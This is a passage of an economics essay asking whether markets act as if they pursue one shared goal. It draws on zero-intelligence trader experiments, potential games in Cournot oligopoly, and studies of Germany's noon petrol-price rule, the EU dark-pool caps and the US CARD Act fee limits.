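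The average price has therefore risen by $15, exactly as it did when every company maximised its profit. This happens because the graph of profit against price is a symmetrical hill, so the most profitable price lies halfway between the two prices at which profit is zero, and so does the average of all the prices in between. With this demand curve, we can't tell from the 75 per cent whether the companies are trying to do well, but we could tell from the spread of their prices. Profit maximisers would all charge $60, while the random companies would charge anything from $20 to $100 and earn about two-thirds as much on average.

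Shalizi draws a conclusion from Becker's paper that he says would have horrified Becker. If markets would look the same however people made their decisions, we can't infer from a market how people decide. So a return of the predicted size doesn't show that the group has a goal or that its members are profit maximisers, because it is consistent with any behaviour that respects the same limits.

Random choice can't always replace purpose, though. An article on the economics site Econlib points out that Becker's argument works only if the change directly alters what people are able to choose. If a regulator punishes booking fees with a small fine, a company that chooses at random will go on charging them until it can no longer afford the fines, whereas a profit maximiser will compare the fine with the fee. *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois 2009) describes a different objection,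 which the economist Israel Kirzner made in an exchange with Becker. Becker's consumers take prices as given, so he had not removed rationality altogether. Kirzner thought that for a market to reach equilibrium, at least some people must be acting on purpose, because someone has to change the prices.

### Can a market do the work without clever traders?

In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder ran a similar test by replacing the people in an experimental market with programs that bid at random. The market was a *double auction*, in which buyers can call out bids and sellers asking prices at any time, and a trade happens as soon as a bid and an asking price meet. Economists already knew that human subjects quickly reach the competitive price in such a market, even though no subject knows what the others are willing to pay or accept.

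*Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments* (Duffy, 2006) describes Gode and Sunder's market of six buyers and six sellers, all computer programs that they called *zero-intelligence traders*. Each buyer had a private value for every unit it could buy, and each seller had a private cost for every unit it could sell. The programs kept no memory of past prices. In one version, they drew their bids and asking prices at random from 0 to 200, even if the trade would lose them money. In the other, buyers drew bids from 0 up to their own value and sellers drew asking prices from their own cost up to 200, a limit Gode and Sunder called a budget constraint. The programs traded for six periods of 30 seconds each, and 13 people traded in a parallel market with four-minute periods.

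They then compared the traders' total profit with the largest total the market could have produced. On average, the unconstrained programs achieved 78.3 per cent of that maximum, the people 97.6 per cent, and the constrained programs 98.7 per cent.

Preventing losing trades is not enough for a market to reach a figure like that. Paola Tubaro's *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (2009) gives a small example in which five buyers' units are worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers' units cost 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. If the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7 and so on, nobody loses, but the total gain is only 5. The best arrangement matches 10 with 1, 8 with 3 and 6 with 5, and leaves the others out, for a total gain of 15. Random bidding under the constraint tends towards the better arrangement because buyers with high values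 draw their bids from a wider range and so tend to bid higher. The auction lets only the highest current bid stand, so these buyers usually trade first.

Gode and Sunder credited the result to the discipline of the market. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, deny that the limit on bids came from the market. A market organiser can reasonably stop buyers from bidding more money than they have. But the organiser does not know how much each buyer values a good, and would have no reason to turn away a buyer who brought more cash than that. Refusing to pay more than your own value is how a sensible buyer behaves, and Gode and Sunder had built that behaviour into the programs. Tubaro agrees that the programs had some intelligence, and places them somewhere between maximising and total stupidity because they improved their position without trying to maximise it.

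I think this objection succeeds against Gode and Sunder's wording but does little to weaken the case for separate firms, which requires only that members refuse to lose money. Random traders don't produce a steady price, however. Gjerstad and Shachat found that the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the constrained programs, against 1.70 for people. The programs' prices tended to settle during a period, but the swings began again in the next. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, accepts that some market outcomes are sensitive to the traders' intelligence while others are robust to it. So if the total gains from trade recover after a rule change, the members may have only avoided losses. If a price returns within days to nearly its old level and stays there, somebody has probably been learning from what others charged, though perhaps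 still only for their own profit.

A price ceiling set above the competitive price can still lower prices, although in theory it should make no difference because the market would settle below it anyway. This happened in experiments with human traders, and Duffy reports that Gode and Sunder found a similar effect with their random traders in 2004. The ceiling cuts off the top of the range from which these programs draw prices, so the average falls. The human traders may have had other reasons, but a rule can move a market without changing anyone's best choice or giving the group a goal.

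### Can "unchanged incentives" explain anything at all?

Someone who believes in collective goals can fairly object that an explanation based on separate profit maximisers can be made to fit any result. If ticket prices go up by $15 after the ban, the companies had an incentive to raise them. If prices go up by $4, the companies must have been afraid of bad publicity. If they go up by $25, there must have been some cost that nobody had noticed. An explanation that fits every result is no better than saying that the market had a goal of recovering the lost money.

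Alchian saw a similar danger in economics. He noted that economists who assume perfect foresight, and then add that people act within the knowledge they have, come very close to saying nothing. The remedy is to name the incentive and the alternatives before the rule takes effect. For the ticket company, this means writing down what each ticket costs, what else the company could charge for, and how much buyers care about the fee (t). The value of t is the easiest to adjust to fit the result, because someone who can choose it afterwards can explain any share between 50 and 100 per cent. But the company could measure t in advance by taking $10 off the price in some towns and $10 off the fee in others. If the lower price brings in ten more buyers and the lower fee brings in five, t is 0.5.

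The forecast can then fail. With t between 0 and 1 and rivals' prices fixed, this model cannot produce a share below 50 per cent unless something blocks the price rise, and it can never produce one above 100 per cent. British letting agents recovered 30 per cent from landlords, which would be too low for the model. This doesn't refute the objection, because the agents had to recover the money from a different group of customers, who could take their business elsewhere. But anyone who wants to explain the 30 per cent by separate incentives needs a different model, and would deserve more credit for having produced it before the cap than after.

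It also matters whether the rule left the incentive unchanged. The economist David Henderson describes an argument by Alchian and Reuben Kessel about firms whose profits are limited by law. A firm that has reached its limit loses nothing by turning away good workers out of prejudice, because it couldn't have kept the extra profit from hiring them. Alchian and Kessel used this to explain why regulated utilities discriminated against Jews. A profit limit changes how much each option is worth to the firm, so we can't predict what the firm will do by removing one option from its old ranking.

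Anyone who thinks that the two ticket companies share a goal should also predict beforehand how much of the fee will come back. If they predict 83 per cent, for the same reasons that separate companies would have to bring back that much, assuming a shared goal has added nothing to the forecast.

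## Can separate firms act exactly as if they shared one objective?

In some markets, an economist can write down a single function of all the firms' choices that is largest exactly where the separate firms end up. A forecast based on that function must then agree with one based on the firms' separate decisions. Someone who knew only the function could predict how the market would respond to a cap on one firm without analysing the firms individually, and might feel justified in saying that the market was trying to maximise the function.

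Margaret Slade's *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?* (1994) studies *oligopolies*, markets with a few firms that each take account of the others. They fall between a monopoly, which maximises its own profit, and a competitive industry, where everyone pursues selfish ends but the market behaves as if one agent were maximising social welfare, the total benefit to buyers and sellers. Slade found necessary and sufficient conditions for an oligopoly's Nash equilibrium to be *observationally equivalent* to the solution of a single maximisation problem, meaning that nobody could tell the two apart by watching what the firms choose. She called the objective in that problem "fictitious".

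### Two springs and one function

The simplest oligopoly dates from 1838, when Augustin Cournot, in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*, imagined two owners of mineral springs who sell the same water. Suppose that the first sells q1 crates a day and the second sells q2, that the water costs nothing to bottle, and that the price in dollars is

price = 120 − q1 − q2.

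Firm 1 earns q1(120 − q1 − q2) dollars a day. If it sells a little more, it earns the price on the extra water but gets less for what it was already selling. Each extra crate lowers the price by $1, so the gain and the loss balance when the price in dollars equals the number of crates the firm sells. This is true for both firms when each sells 40 crates and the price is $40. This is the Nash equilibrium, and each firm earns $1,600 a day.

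Now take a function that looks as if it belongs to the pair:

F = 120(q1 + q2) − q1² − q2² − q1q2.

With q2 fixed, F rises with q1 until 120 − 2q1 − q2 = 0, which is firm 1's condition rearranged. The same step for q2 gives firm 2's condition. So F reaches its maximum of 4,800 at 40 crates each.

It is easier to see why this works if we write F another way:

F = q1(120 − q1 − q2) + q2(120 − q2).

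The first part of F is firm 1's profit. The second is what firm 2 would earn if firm 1 produced nothing, and firm 1 cannot change that amount. So whenever firm 1 changes its output, F and firm 1's profit change by the same amount. The terms can also be regrouped so that the first part is firm 2's profit, and the same then holds for firm 2.

Suppose both firms start at 30 crates. Firm 1 moves to 40, which raises its profit from $1,800 to $2,000 and F from 4,500 to 4,700. Firm 2 loses $300 because the price has fallen, but that loss has no effect on F. Firm 2 then moves to 40 as well, which raises its profit by $100 and brings F to its maximum of 4,800. Each owner considered only their own profit, yet their moves together maximized F and reduced their combined profit by $400 a day.

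### When does such a function exist?

The game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley, in *Potential Games* (1996), called F a *potential function*. When one member changes its choice and the others stay put, a potential function changes by exactly as much as that member's payoff. If the payoffs are smooth and each firm chooses a single number from a continuous range, an exact potential exists when, for every pair of firms,

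∂²π1/∂q1∂q2 = ∂²π2/∂q1∂q2,

where π1 and π2 are the two profits. The left side measures how much an extra crate from firm 2 changes what firm 1 gains by selling one more. The right side measures the same effect in the other direction. At the springs each is −1, so the test succeeds.

The two effects have to match because F can have only one value for each pair of outputs. When both owners go from 30 crates to 40, the gains each makes from its own move add up to $300, whichever owner goes first. If the total depended on the order, F would have two different values at 40 crates each.

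Some markets fail even a much looser test, which requires only that some shared function rise whenever a firm makes a move that benefits it. Suppose a designer shoe shop and a copycat can each rent on the High Street or in Mill Lane. The copycat earns more beside the designer, and the designer earns more away from the copycat. Both start on the High Street. The designer moves to Mill Lane, the copycat follows, the designer moves back, and the copycat follows again. Each move raised the earnings of the shop that made it, so the function would have to be higher at the end than at the start. That is impossible, because both shops are back where they began. Their moves therefore can't be described as jointly increasing any single objective.

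For a market like the springs, Monderer and Shapley pointed out that the equilibrium would be the same if every firm received F as its payoff. They asked what the firms could be said to maximise jointly, and said they had no answer. F is an odd thing to want because its level has no meaning. *Learning in Nonzero-Sum Stochastic Games with Potentials* (2021) gives the same two-firm function plus an arbitrary constant, which can take any value without changing the predicted outputs.

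### What happens when a rule limits one spring?

Suppose a water authority limits spring 1 to 20 crates a day. If firm 2 stayed at 40, the price would rise to $60, and firm 2 would gain by selling more. It would raise its sales to 50 crates, which brings the price down to $50. Firm 1 would like to sell 35, but the cap prevents it. With q1 fixed at 20, the potential F is 2,000 + 100q2 − q2², which is largest when q2 is 50, so it still correctly predicts firm 2's output under the cap.

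If one family owned both springs, it would maximise joint profit:

120(q1 + q2) − q1² − q2² − 2q1q2.

This differs from F only in the last term, which has doubled because the family, like the owner of both ice-cream vans, counts how much each spring's sales reduce the other's income. The family sells 60 crates in total at $60 each. Cournot wrote that if the two proprietors agreed to seek the largest joint income, the results would be "entirely different", and consumers would be no better off than under a monopoly.

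Because the water is free to bottle, the family doesn't care which spring it comes from. Suppose the family has been taking 30 crates from each. When the authority limits spring 1 to 20, the family takes 40 from spring 2 and still has 60 in total.

| | Outputs before | Price before | Outputs after | Price after | Share of lost output made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate firms | 40 and 40 | $40 | 20 and 50 | $50 | 50% |
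| Single owner | 30 and 30 | $60 | 20 and 40 | $60 | 100% |

Spring 2 adds ten crates in both cases, so an investigator who saw only those ten crates would learn nothing about who owned what. The two rows differ in how much spring 1 lost and in whether the price moved.

Saying that the market maximises F only redescribes the separate firms' incentives. We built F from those incentives, so it predicts 20 and 50 just as they do. The claim that the market maximises joint profit, however, could turn out to be false, because it predicts a different price before the cap and no change in price afterwards. If the price at the springs rises from $40 to $50, the firms are not maximising joint profit, however well F fits.

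The cap also shows that combined earnings can mislead. The separate firms together earned $3,200 a day before the cap and $3,500 after it, while F fell from 4,800 to 4,500. Firm 1's daily earnings fell by $600, and firm 2's rose by $900. The authority had held back output for the firms, but someone who read only the combined accounts might suspect that the owners had used the rule to hide a deal.

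*A Gibbsian approach to potential game theory* treats the potential of separate Cournot firms and the joint profit of colluding ones as two cases of one formula. For the springs, the number in front of q1q2 is 1 for separate firms and 2 for the family, but it can also fall in between. If each owner still looked after its own money but held shares in the other spring, and so counted a dollar of the rival's profit as 50 cents, the number would be 1.5 and spring 2 would make up 75 per cent of the lost output.

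Two rivals who limited their sales for fear of retaliation might also sell 60 crates between them. But the move to 20 crates for firm 1 and 40 for firm 2 would cut firm 1's profit from $1,800 to $1,200 while raising firm 2's to $2,400, so firm 1 would want a reason to accept it, such as a payment from firm 2.

### How many objectives can one market have?

If the springs had F as a goal, we would expect there to be a fact about which goal it was. But other functions do just as well. Multiply the outputs and the price together:

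W = q1q2(120 − q1 − q2).

As long as both firms sell something at a positive price, W rises whenever one owner makes a change that raises its own profit and falls whenever the change lowers it. W is largest when each firm sells 40 crates or, if firm 1 is limited to 20, when firm 2 sells 50. But F is higher when the firms sell 59 crates and 1 crate than when they sell 10 each, while W is lower. Neither owner can move the market between those two outcomes alone, so we couldn't tell from the behavior of separate owners which ranking the market "really" had.

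A function can also fit the market's behaviour perfectly until the rule changes. In *Two Remarks on Cournot Equilibria*, Bergstrom and Varian considered what such an equilibrium maximises. One candidate comes from adding the two owners' conditions, which gives 240 − 3(q1 + q2) = 0. A planner would choose the same total if it maximised social welfare plus joint profit, with equal weight on each. This objective has some appeal because it puts the oligopoly halfway between Slade's competitive industry and her monopolist. Before the cap, the planner and the market both choose 80 crates, so observing the market then would give no reason to doubt that it maximises this objective. After the cap, the planner would take 60 crates from spring 2 to keep the total at 80, but the real firm 2 sells 50.

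With a third spring, the same behaviour even fits opposite accounts of the group. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) shows that when three or more firms choose quantities and demand is a straight line, the game is strategically equivalent both to one in which all players want the same thing and to a *zero-sum* game, in which whatever one player wins the others lose. Suppose each owner receives a daily payment that depends only on how much the other two sell. No owner can affect its own payment, so the payments change nobody's decisions. One set of payments would give all three owners equal takings every day, and another would make their takings always add up to zero. In both cases they would sell the same quantities as they would with no payments. Their behaviour is therefore no better evidence that they share an objective than that their objectives are opposed.

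Yildiz (2024) similarly notes in his lecture slides, *Potential Games*, that players may respond to changes as though they had a common payoff even when they are in considerable conflict. One of his examples is the Prisoners' Dilemma, in which each player does better by letting the other down, but both end up worse off when both do so. The standing concert crowd is the same dilemma with many more players. If standing improves each person's view by the same amount, however many others are already standing, the potential is the number of people standing. It is therefore highest when everyone stands, even though the audience would vote against that outcome.

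### How much does the share made up reveal?

In the table, the family makes up all of the lost output and the separate firms make up half. That pattern depends on the costs, so a full return does not always mean that the firms have a common owner.

Suppose water gets harder to draw as a spring gives more, so that q crates from one spring cost q² dollars. The family now takes 20 crates from each spring and charges $80. If the authority limits spring 1 to 10, the family raises spring 2 only to 25, because each extra crate there costs more to draw. It makes up half of the loss, the same share that the separate firms made up when water was free. Separate firms with these rising costs would make up a quarter, half as much as the family. But an investigator who saw the family make up 50 per cent and didn't know the costs could easily mistake it for separate firms.

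The opposite mistake is just as easy. Suppose every crate costs $40 to produce and anyone can open a spring at that cost. Whenever the price rises above $40, newcomers arrive, and whenever it drops below, some springs close, so the market settles at 80 crates and a price of $40. If the authority limits one of these small firms, newcomers replace every crate it would have sold. The share made up is 100 per cent, and nobody involved needs to care about the total. A single owner with the same cost would also make up the whole loss, but would sell 40 crates at $80. The share is the same, and the price tells the two apart, provided that the investigator knows what a crate costs. (A price of $40 meant a healthy profit at the original two springs, where the water was free.)

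A shared owner also doesn't always restore more of an outcome than rivals do. The rival ticket companies made up more of their lost fee than a single owner would have, because the ban hit both of them at once. The cap, by contrast, hits only one spring, and the other spring's owner holds back because every extra crate lowers the price of its own water. Before interpreting a large return, someone has to work out whether a single owner or rivals would restore more under that particular rule.

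### Which markets have a potential?

The two springs pass the test because demand is a straight line. With straight-line demand, any number of quantity-setting firms pass it, whatever form their costs take. If demand is curved, the two cross-derivatives generally match only where both firms sell the same amount, so there is no exact potential. There may still be an *ordinal potential*, which only has to move in the same direction as the payoff of whichever firm is changing its choice. W is an ordinal potential, and a function built like it also works for curved demand when all firms have the same constant cost per unit.

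The result also extends to firms that sell in several markets. *Network Cournot Competition* (2014) proves that when each firm supplies some of a network of markets, an ordinal potential exists whatever the firms' costs, as long as the price in each market falls linearly as the quantity sold there rises. If costs rise at a steady or increasing rate, the potential is also concave, so a computer can find the equilibrium by repeatedly increasing the potential, without getting stuck at a lower peak. In *Multi-market Oligopoly of Equal Capacity* (2020), every firm has the same fixed capacity to divide among markets, and the only equilibrium is the potential's unique maximum.

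The problem is harder for most shops, which set prices and sell many products. *Oligopoly, Complementarities, and Transformed Potentials* (Nocke and Schutz, 2025) identifies two broad families of demand under which such firms can still act as if they shared one objective. In the first, the ratio between the sales of any two products doesn't depend on the price of a third. If the price of cola rises, for example, lemonade and tea still sell in the same proportion to each other. Two standard models, logit and constant elasticity of substitution, have this property. Each firm's profit is then a term shared by all the firms multiplied by a term that depends only on its own prices. Multiplying the shared term by every firm's own term gives an ordinal potential, for much the same reason that W works.

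The second family generalises straight-line demand and has an exact potential. The two ticket companies belong to it as long as their fees are fixed. When they raised their prices after the ban, they too were increasing a common function, though we could forecast those prices without using that function.

Nocke and Schutz also proved that, under some technical conditions, these two families are the only ones that qualify regardless of who owns which product and what the products cost. Their proof allows the same increasing transformation, such as a logarithm, of every firm's profit. It doesn't rule out other ordinal potentials, because nobody has a complete test for those. They found further cases that qualify under a fixed pattern of ownership. One resembles one-stop shopping, where bread and butter from the same supermarket sell together while the supermarkets compete. In those cases, the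 market could lose this kind of potential if one firm sold products to another, and it would be strange for a group to lose its goal that way.

Price regulation does less damage. Nocke and Schutz show that their first family still has an equilibrium under any set of price caps and floors, because the potential still has a highest point among the allowed prices. The regulator rules out some prices, and the firms settle where the potential is highest among the rest. So in these markets, an outcome that returns by a new route can look very much like the result of a search for the best remaining way to a goal.

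### Does the function ever add anything?

A potential can make a game easier to solve and help identify which equilibria are likely to last. In *The Fictitious Payoff Function*, Slade (1989) used one to solve a class of games that unfold over time by ordinary maximisation, which is easier than solving for several players at once. Slade's later paper shows that equilibria which are not maxima of the potential are generically unstable, so almost any small disturbance moves the players away from them.

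The redescription can also be tested, because it repeats an account of the members that could be wrong. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2011), in *The empirical content of Cournot competition*, derived the conditions that equilibrium prices and quantities must meet to fit separate Cournot firms, without assuming any particular form for demand or costs. If the data from the springs violated those conditions, they would be evidence against both the account of separate owners and F.

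The best case for F as something more comes from markets with several equilibria. Suppose two cafés on an out-of-town square decide separately whether to open on Sundays. If both open, the square draws a crowd and each earns $300. A café that opens alone loses $400, and one that stays closed earns nothing. Both opening and both staying closed are Nash equilibria, so we can't use the definition of an equilibrium to predict which will occur. But the potential differs between them. If we set it at 0 when both cafés are closed, it falls to −400 when one opens and rises to −100 when the other follows, so it is highest when both stay closed. According to work that Nocke and Schutz cite, the equilibrium that maximises the potential is also robust when players have incomplete information about the game.

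That is a real prediction, and the idea of a Nash equilibrium alone doesn't supply it, but we can also derive it from the owners' incentives. Each would lose $400 by opening alone and gain only $300 if both opened, so an owner who thinks the other has at most an even chance of opening should stay at home. It is a separate question whether a forecast like this could ever be enough to make the square an agent. If it were, the agent would have a peculiar goal, since it would keep both cafés shut on a day when they could have earned $600 between them.

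## What happened in markets when the rules changed?

When we invent a ticket company or a mineral spring, we can choose its costs and calculate exactly how much of an outcome should return after a rule change. Economists who study real rule changes rarely know those costs, so they have to compare prices before and after the change, or compare what the rule covers with something similar that it doesn't cover.

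The results vary. German petrol stations earned more on each litre after a rule restricted their pricing. When European regulators closed one method of trading shares out of public view, about half of that trading moved to other methods that were also partly hidden. American banks lost billions of dollars a year in credit card fees after a rule change and do not seem to have recovered the money.

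### Germany's noon rule

Since 1 April 2026, petrol stations in Germany may raise their prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time. The government introduced the rule to make prices easier to follow and reduce short spikes during the energy crisis that followed the start of the Iran War in February. Before the rule, prices went through seven or eight cycles a day, each with a sharp rise and a gradual decline.

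Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, made the first evaluation, for the research institutes ZEW and DICE. They took prices from about 15,000 stations for two weeks on either side of 1 April. To calculate each station's *margin*, they subtracted taxes and the three-day average wholesale price of fuel in the Amsterdam–Rotterdam–Antwerp region from its price. They then tested whether margins jumped on 1 April by more than their earlier trend would suggest, after allowing for weekdays and holidays.

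The margin on petrol jumped by about 6 cents a litre. The increase peaked at roughly 8 cents in the first week, which included Easter, and then settled a little below 6. The estimated increase for diesel was 2 to 3 cents, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Diesel was in short supply worldwide at the time, and its margins had been swinging widely before the rule began.

The petrol margin ended up higher than it had been before the rule, so "return" is not quite the right word. The increase counts against the idea that the stations were already maximising their joint profit. The rule only took options away, and a single owner can't earn more with fewer options, since it could have charged the same prices without the rule. Separate firms can earn more this way, as the two spring owners did when the water authority limited spring 1. So if the noon rule raised the stations' total profit,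 they had not been acting as a single owner in March, though they might have begun to coordinate in April. A higher margin doesn't necessarily mean a higher profit, however, because a station that earns more per litre may sell fewer litres.

The study had no comparison group, because every station in Germany came under the rule on the same day. Its findings therefore depend on the assumption that margins would otherwise have continued on their earlier path, which is a strong assumption a month into a war. Petrol margins were steady in late March and the jump was large, which makes it more likely that the rule caused the rise. But four weeks of data cannot show whether the rise lasted.

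### Why would a station start high?

Even a station with no rivals could have a reason to charge more at noon. Denter (2026), in *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation*, models a single station over a day with two periods. The station knows how strong demand is when it sets each price, but in the second period it may only keep or cut its price.

Suppose that a litre costs the station €1.80, and that with straight-line demand its best price is €2.00 when demand is low and €2.20 when demand is high. At noon demand is low, and there is a one-in-three chance of a busy evening. If the station charges €2.00 now, it will be stuck at €2.00 when the evening crowd arrives. Its best price lies between the two, and in Denter's formula the higher price counts in proportion to its probability:

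(2.00 + ⅓ × 2.20) ÷ (1 + ⅓) = 2.05.

The station earns slightly less in the afternoon in exchange for a higher price if the evening is busy. If the evening is quiet, it cuts its price to €2.00.

This explains why prices start high and then drift down, but it doesn't explain a higher average. Without the rule, the station would charge €2.00 in the afternoon and, on average, about €2.07 in the evening. With the rule, it charges €2.05 and then about €2.02. The average is €2.03 either way, and buyers as a whole gain from the rule because petrol is cheaper when more people want it.

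Denter shows that the average price rises if high demand is likely enough and far stronger than low demand. The station then charges its busy-evening price from noon, whatever demand is like. In the model, though, that price is so high that when demand is low, nobody buys until the evening. German drivers kept filling up in the afternoon, so I doubt that this mechanism alone produced the extra 6 cents. Denter expects the effect to be stronger in a day with more periods and leaves open how competition would change it. Siemroth's *The Optimal Reset-Hour of a Once-Daily Petrol Price Increase Limit* (2026) includes competing stations to find the hour for price rises that would keep average prices lowest.

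At the end of June, stations had an unusually clear reason to raise prices early. A temporary fuel tax cut of 16.7 cents a litre was due to end on 1 July, and a station that waited until that day could not raise its price before noon. According to *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026), a report by Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, the data suggest that stations brought part of the increase forward because of the rule. Petrol rose 16.9 cents a litre from 28 June to 1 July, and only 9.6 cents of that came after 30 June. Wholesale prices were also rising, so the tax doesn't explain the whole increase. Each station had enough reason to raise its price early even if it didn't care what the others earned.

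Jung and colleagues raise the possibility that the noon rule also made coordination easier. Before April, if the owner of one of the two petrol stations that face each other across a road raised the price at ten in the morning, they might lose customers until the other station followed, and they couldn't know when that would be. Now both stations can raise their prices only at noon, so an owner who does so can expect the other to do the same.

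### Why did the small chains raise their margins more?

Jung and colleagues also grouped the stations by brand size. Petrol margins rose by about 6.7 cents at brands with fewer than 50 stations, 6.4 cents at medium-sized brands and 5.9 cents at brands with 400 or more. The rises in the smallest and largest groups differed by less than a cent, so most of the rise was common to all three groups, as we would expect under any of the three explanations.

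Justus Haucap, who co-wrote the study, suggests in ZEW's *The 12 O'Clock Fuel Regulation* (2026) that large companies held back because competition authorities are more likely to investigate them. That would be a plausible separate incentive, but he offered it after seeing the result, and market power could as easily have explained the opposite result.

A move towards joint profit could produce the same gap. Like the family with two ice-cream vans, a large chain already has a reason to compete less aggressively, which an independent station lacks. If all of them began to maximise joint profit, the independents would probably raise their prices more because they would have more to change.

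The gap does count slightly against a pact among the large chains alone. Independents outside such a pact could keep their prices a little lower and attract the chains' customers, so we would expect their margins to rise less. Apart from that, the uneven rises fit separate choices and joint profit about equally well. (The regional figures are even harder to use. The study's introduction describes the effect as weaker or absent in eastern Germany, whereas its regression table has petrol margins rising more in the east than in the west.)

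Independent stations have since called for an end to the rule, according to the German news report *Freie Tankstellen fordern Ende der 12-Uhr-Regel*. If all the stations shared the goal of wider margins, it would be odd for the independents, which widened theirs most, to oppose the rule. But they may have lost customers, and businesses have also complained of practical problems in applying the rule.

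### What do later figures and Austria add?

The Bundeskartellamt reported in July that, by the second quarter of 2026, German fuel prices were rising by about 7.3 per cent at noon and losing almost 80 per cent of that rise by six in the evening. Stations' petrol margins in May and June were nearly 2 cents higher than in the first quarter, and their diesel margins were more than 3 cents higher. We can't attribute the wider margins to the noon rule, because the figures cover the two months of the tax cut, and the authority links them to stations that did not pass the whole cut on to drivers.

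Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel* reports that the federal government's first evaluation found that fuel had probably not become cheaper, but that prices were steadier over the day. In September the question of abolishing the rule reached the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, and ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) noted that prices had not fallen as hoped. Nobody seems to have published an estimate for a longer period that separates the rule's effect from other influences on fuel prices.

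Austria has had a similar rule since 2011, but its effects are disputed. Maike Becker and colleagues compared Austria with a weighted mixture of places without such a rule. Denter says their study found lower prices, especially for petrol, while Jung and colleagues cite it among evidence that, taken together, shows no clear effect on average prices. When Haucap and Hans Christian Müller tested the Austrian rule in laboratory markets, it tended to raise prices and profits.

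Even a firm Austrian result might not carry over to Germany. Germany publishes every station's prices, but Austria publishes only those of the cheaper half, so an Austrian station has to keep its price down if it wants drivers to see it. The two countries put the same limit on price rises but gave stations different reasons to compete, so stations that each maximised their own profit could well have responded differently in the two countries.

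### Where did hidden share trading go?

An investor selling a large holding of shares has good reason to keep the sale quiet. On an ordinary exchange, traders display their orders, and anyone who sees a big sale coming can sell first and push the price down. In a *dark pool*, nobody sees the orders before they trade. Regulators worry that if too many people trade this way, the public prices that everyone relies on will become less accurate.

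MiFID II, the European Union's 2018 rulebook for financial markets, capped trading in dark pools to move it back onto the public exchanges. If dark pools together handled more than 8 per cent of the trading in a company's shares over 12 months, they had to stop dealing in those shares for six months. Each pool also had its own cap of 4 per cent. Neither cap covered large block trades. The first bans took effect on 12 March 2018.

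In a preliminary draft, *Quasi-Dark Trading*, Johann, Putnins and colleagues (2019) followed the shares of 1,082 companies until May 2018. The ban covered 614 of them. Banned and unbanned shares differed from the start, so the researchers gave more weight to unbanned shares that resembled the banned ones. As a second check, they compared shares just above the 8 per cent line with shares just below it.

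Before the ban, about 5.25 per cent of trading in the affected shares took place in the kind of dark pool that the ban closed. Afterwards none did. Total trading did not change noticeably, so the orders must have gone somewhere else. The first method gave these estimates:

| Way of trading | What others can see before a trade | Change in market share (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Public exchanges, continuous trading | Orders and prices | about +1.0 |
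| Periodic auctions, usually under a second long | A likely price and volume, only during the auction | +1.3 |
| Dealers who trade from their own stock | Quotes for small amounts | +0.8 |
| Large block trades in dark pools | Nothing | +0.6 |

So 2.7 percentage points moved to ways of trading that were still partly or wholly hidden, nearly three times as much as moved to the public exchanges. That is about half of the 5.25 per cent that had been in the closed pools, and nearly three-quarters of the part that the study could trace. The second method gave similar increases for auctions and blocks but did not confirm the gains for dealers or public exchanges.

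An administrative mistake also gave the study a comparison group. Trading venues had sent incomplete or incorrect data on 24 companies whose shares should have been in the March ban, so the ban didn't apply to those shares until April. They showed no significant shift in trading in March. Once the ban applied to them, trading moved towards periodic auctions and dealers, as it had for the other shares. This makes it hard to argue that a wider market change caused the shift. The German study had no similar comparison.

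Separate motives explain this pattern well. Johann and colleagues reasoned from what each kind of trader wants, and concluded that an investor who likes to stay hidden will pick the closest substitute. No investor has to care what share of all trading is dark. The companies that run trading venues had their own reasons to help. They saw the ban coming, and some started periodic auctions or new venues for block trades before it took effect. The substitutes were imperfect, however. Tim Cave, an analyst quoted in Markets Media's *Volumes Rise in European Dark Pools*, found that after the first bans expired in September 2018, dark trading rose gradually to 9.1 per cent of trading on exchanges.

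The 8 per cent line also offers a small test of whether the dark pools shared a goal. Suppose one company had owned all of them, and dark trading in a share was heading for 8.5 per cent. The owner could have turned away about one order in seventeen, stayed at 8 per cent and avoided a six-month ban. A separate pool that turned orders away would lose all of that business itself, while most of the benefit would go to the other pools. If the pools had acted as one, we would expect an unusual number of shares just below the line. Johann and colleagues plotted the number of shares near the line, to check that nobody had manipulated their comparison, and saw no obvious jump. They thought it unlikely that all the venues would collude to keep shares under the cap.

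I think this is the best evidence in the three studies against a collective goal, but it is weak. Most of the 12 months fell in 2017, before the caps applied, and the pools may have doubted that the regulator could count accurately, which at first it could not. The study also measured how much trading each kind of venue handled, not who was trading, so it can't show whether the investors who left the dark pools were the same ones who turned up in the auctions.

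### Credit card fees that stayed down

The American CARD Act of 2009 limited several credit card fees from 2010, including late fees. Banks could no longer charge customers for going over their credit limit unless the customers had agreed to such fees in advance. Critics said that if the government limited one fee, banks would raise another charge or lend less.

*Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) tested this with records of 160 million accounts at the eight largest American banks from 2008 to 2012. The Act covered consumer cards but not small business cards, so the business cards served as a comparison group. The two kinds of card are very similar. Banks check the applicant's personal credit score for both, and many people use business cards for private spending. Fees and interest charges on the two had also moved in parallel before the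 Act.

The limits cut fees by an amount equal to 1.6 per cent of what cardholders borrowed each year, or $22.58 per account and $11.9 billion across the country. Customers with low credit scores saved $57.69 each, mostly because fees for going over the limit fell sharply.

The banks do not seem to have recovered the money. The best estimate of the share they made up through higher interest was about zero. Agarwal and colleagues also found no cut in credit limits and no rise in interest on new accounts, where banks had more freedom to change the terms. The estimate is imprecise, though. It rules out a share above 61 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but the banks could still have recovered a substantial share.

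Banks that each maximise their own profit would recover all the lost fee revenue in two situations. In a perfectly competitive market, the total price of a card only just covers its cost, so a bank that loses a fee has to raise another charge or lose money. And if cardholders notice fees as clearly as interest rates, a bank can replace a fee with higher interest without losing customers. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a limit on fees can save cardholders money only if competition is imperfect and they partly overlook the fees.

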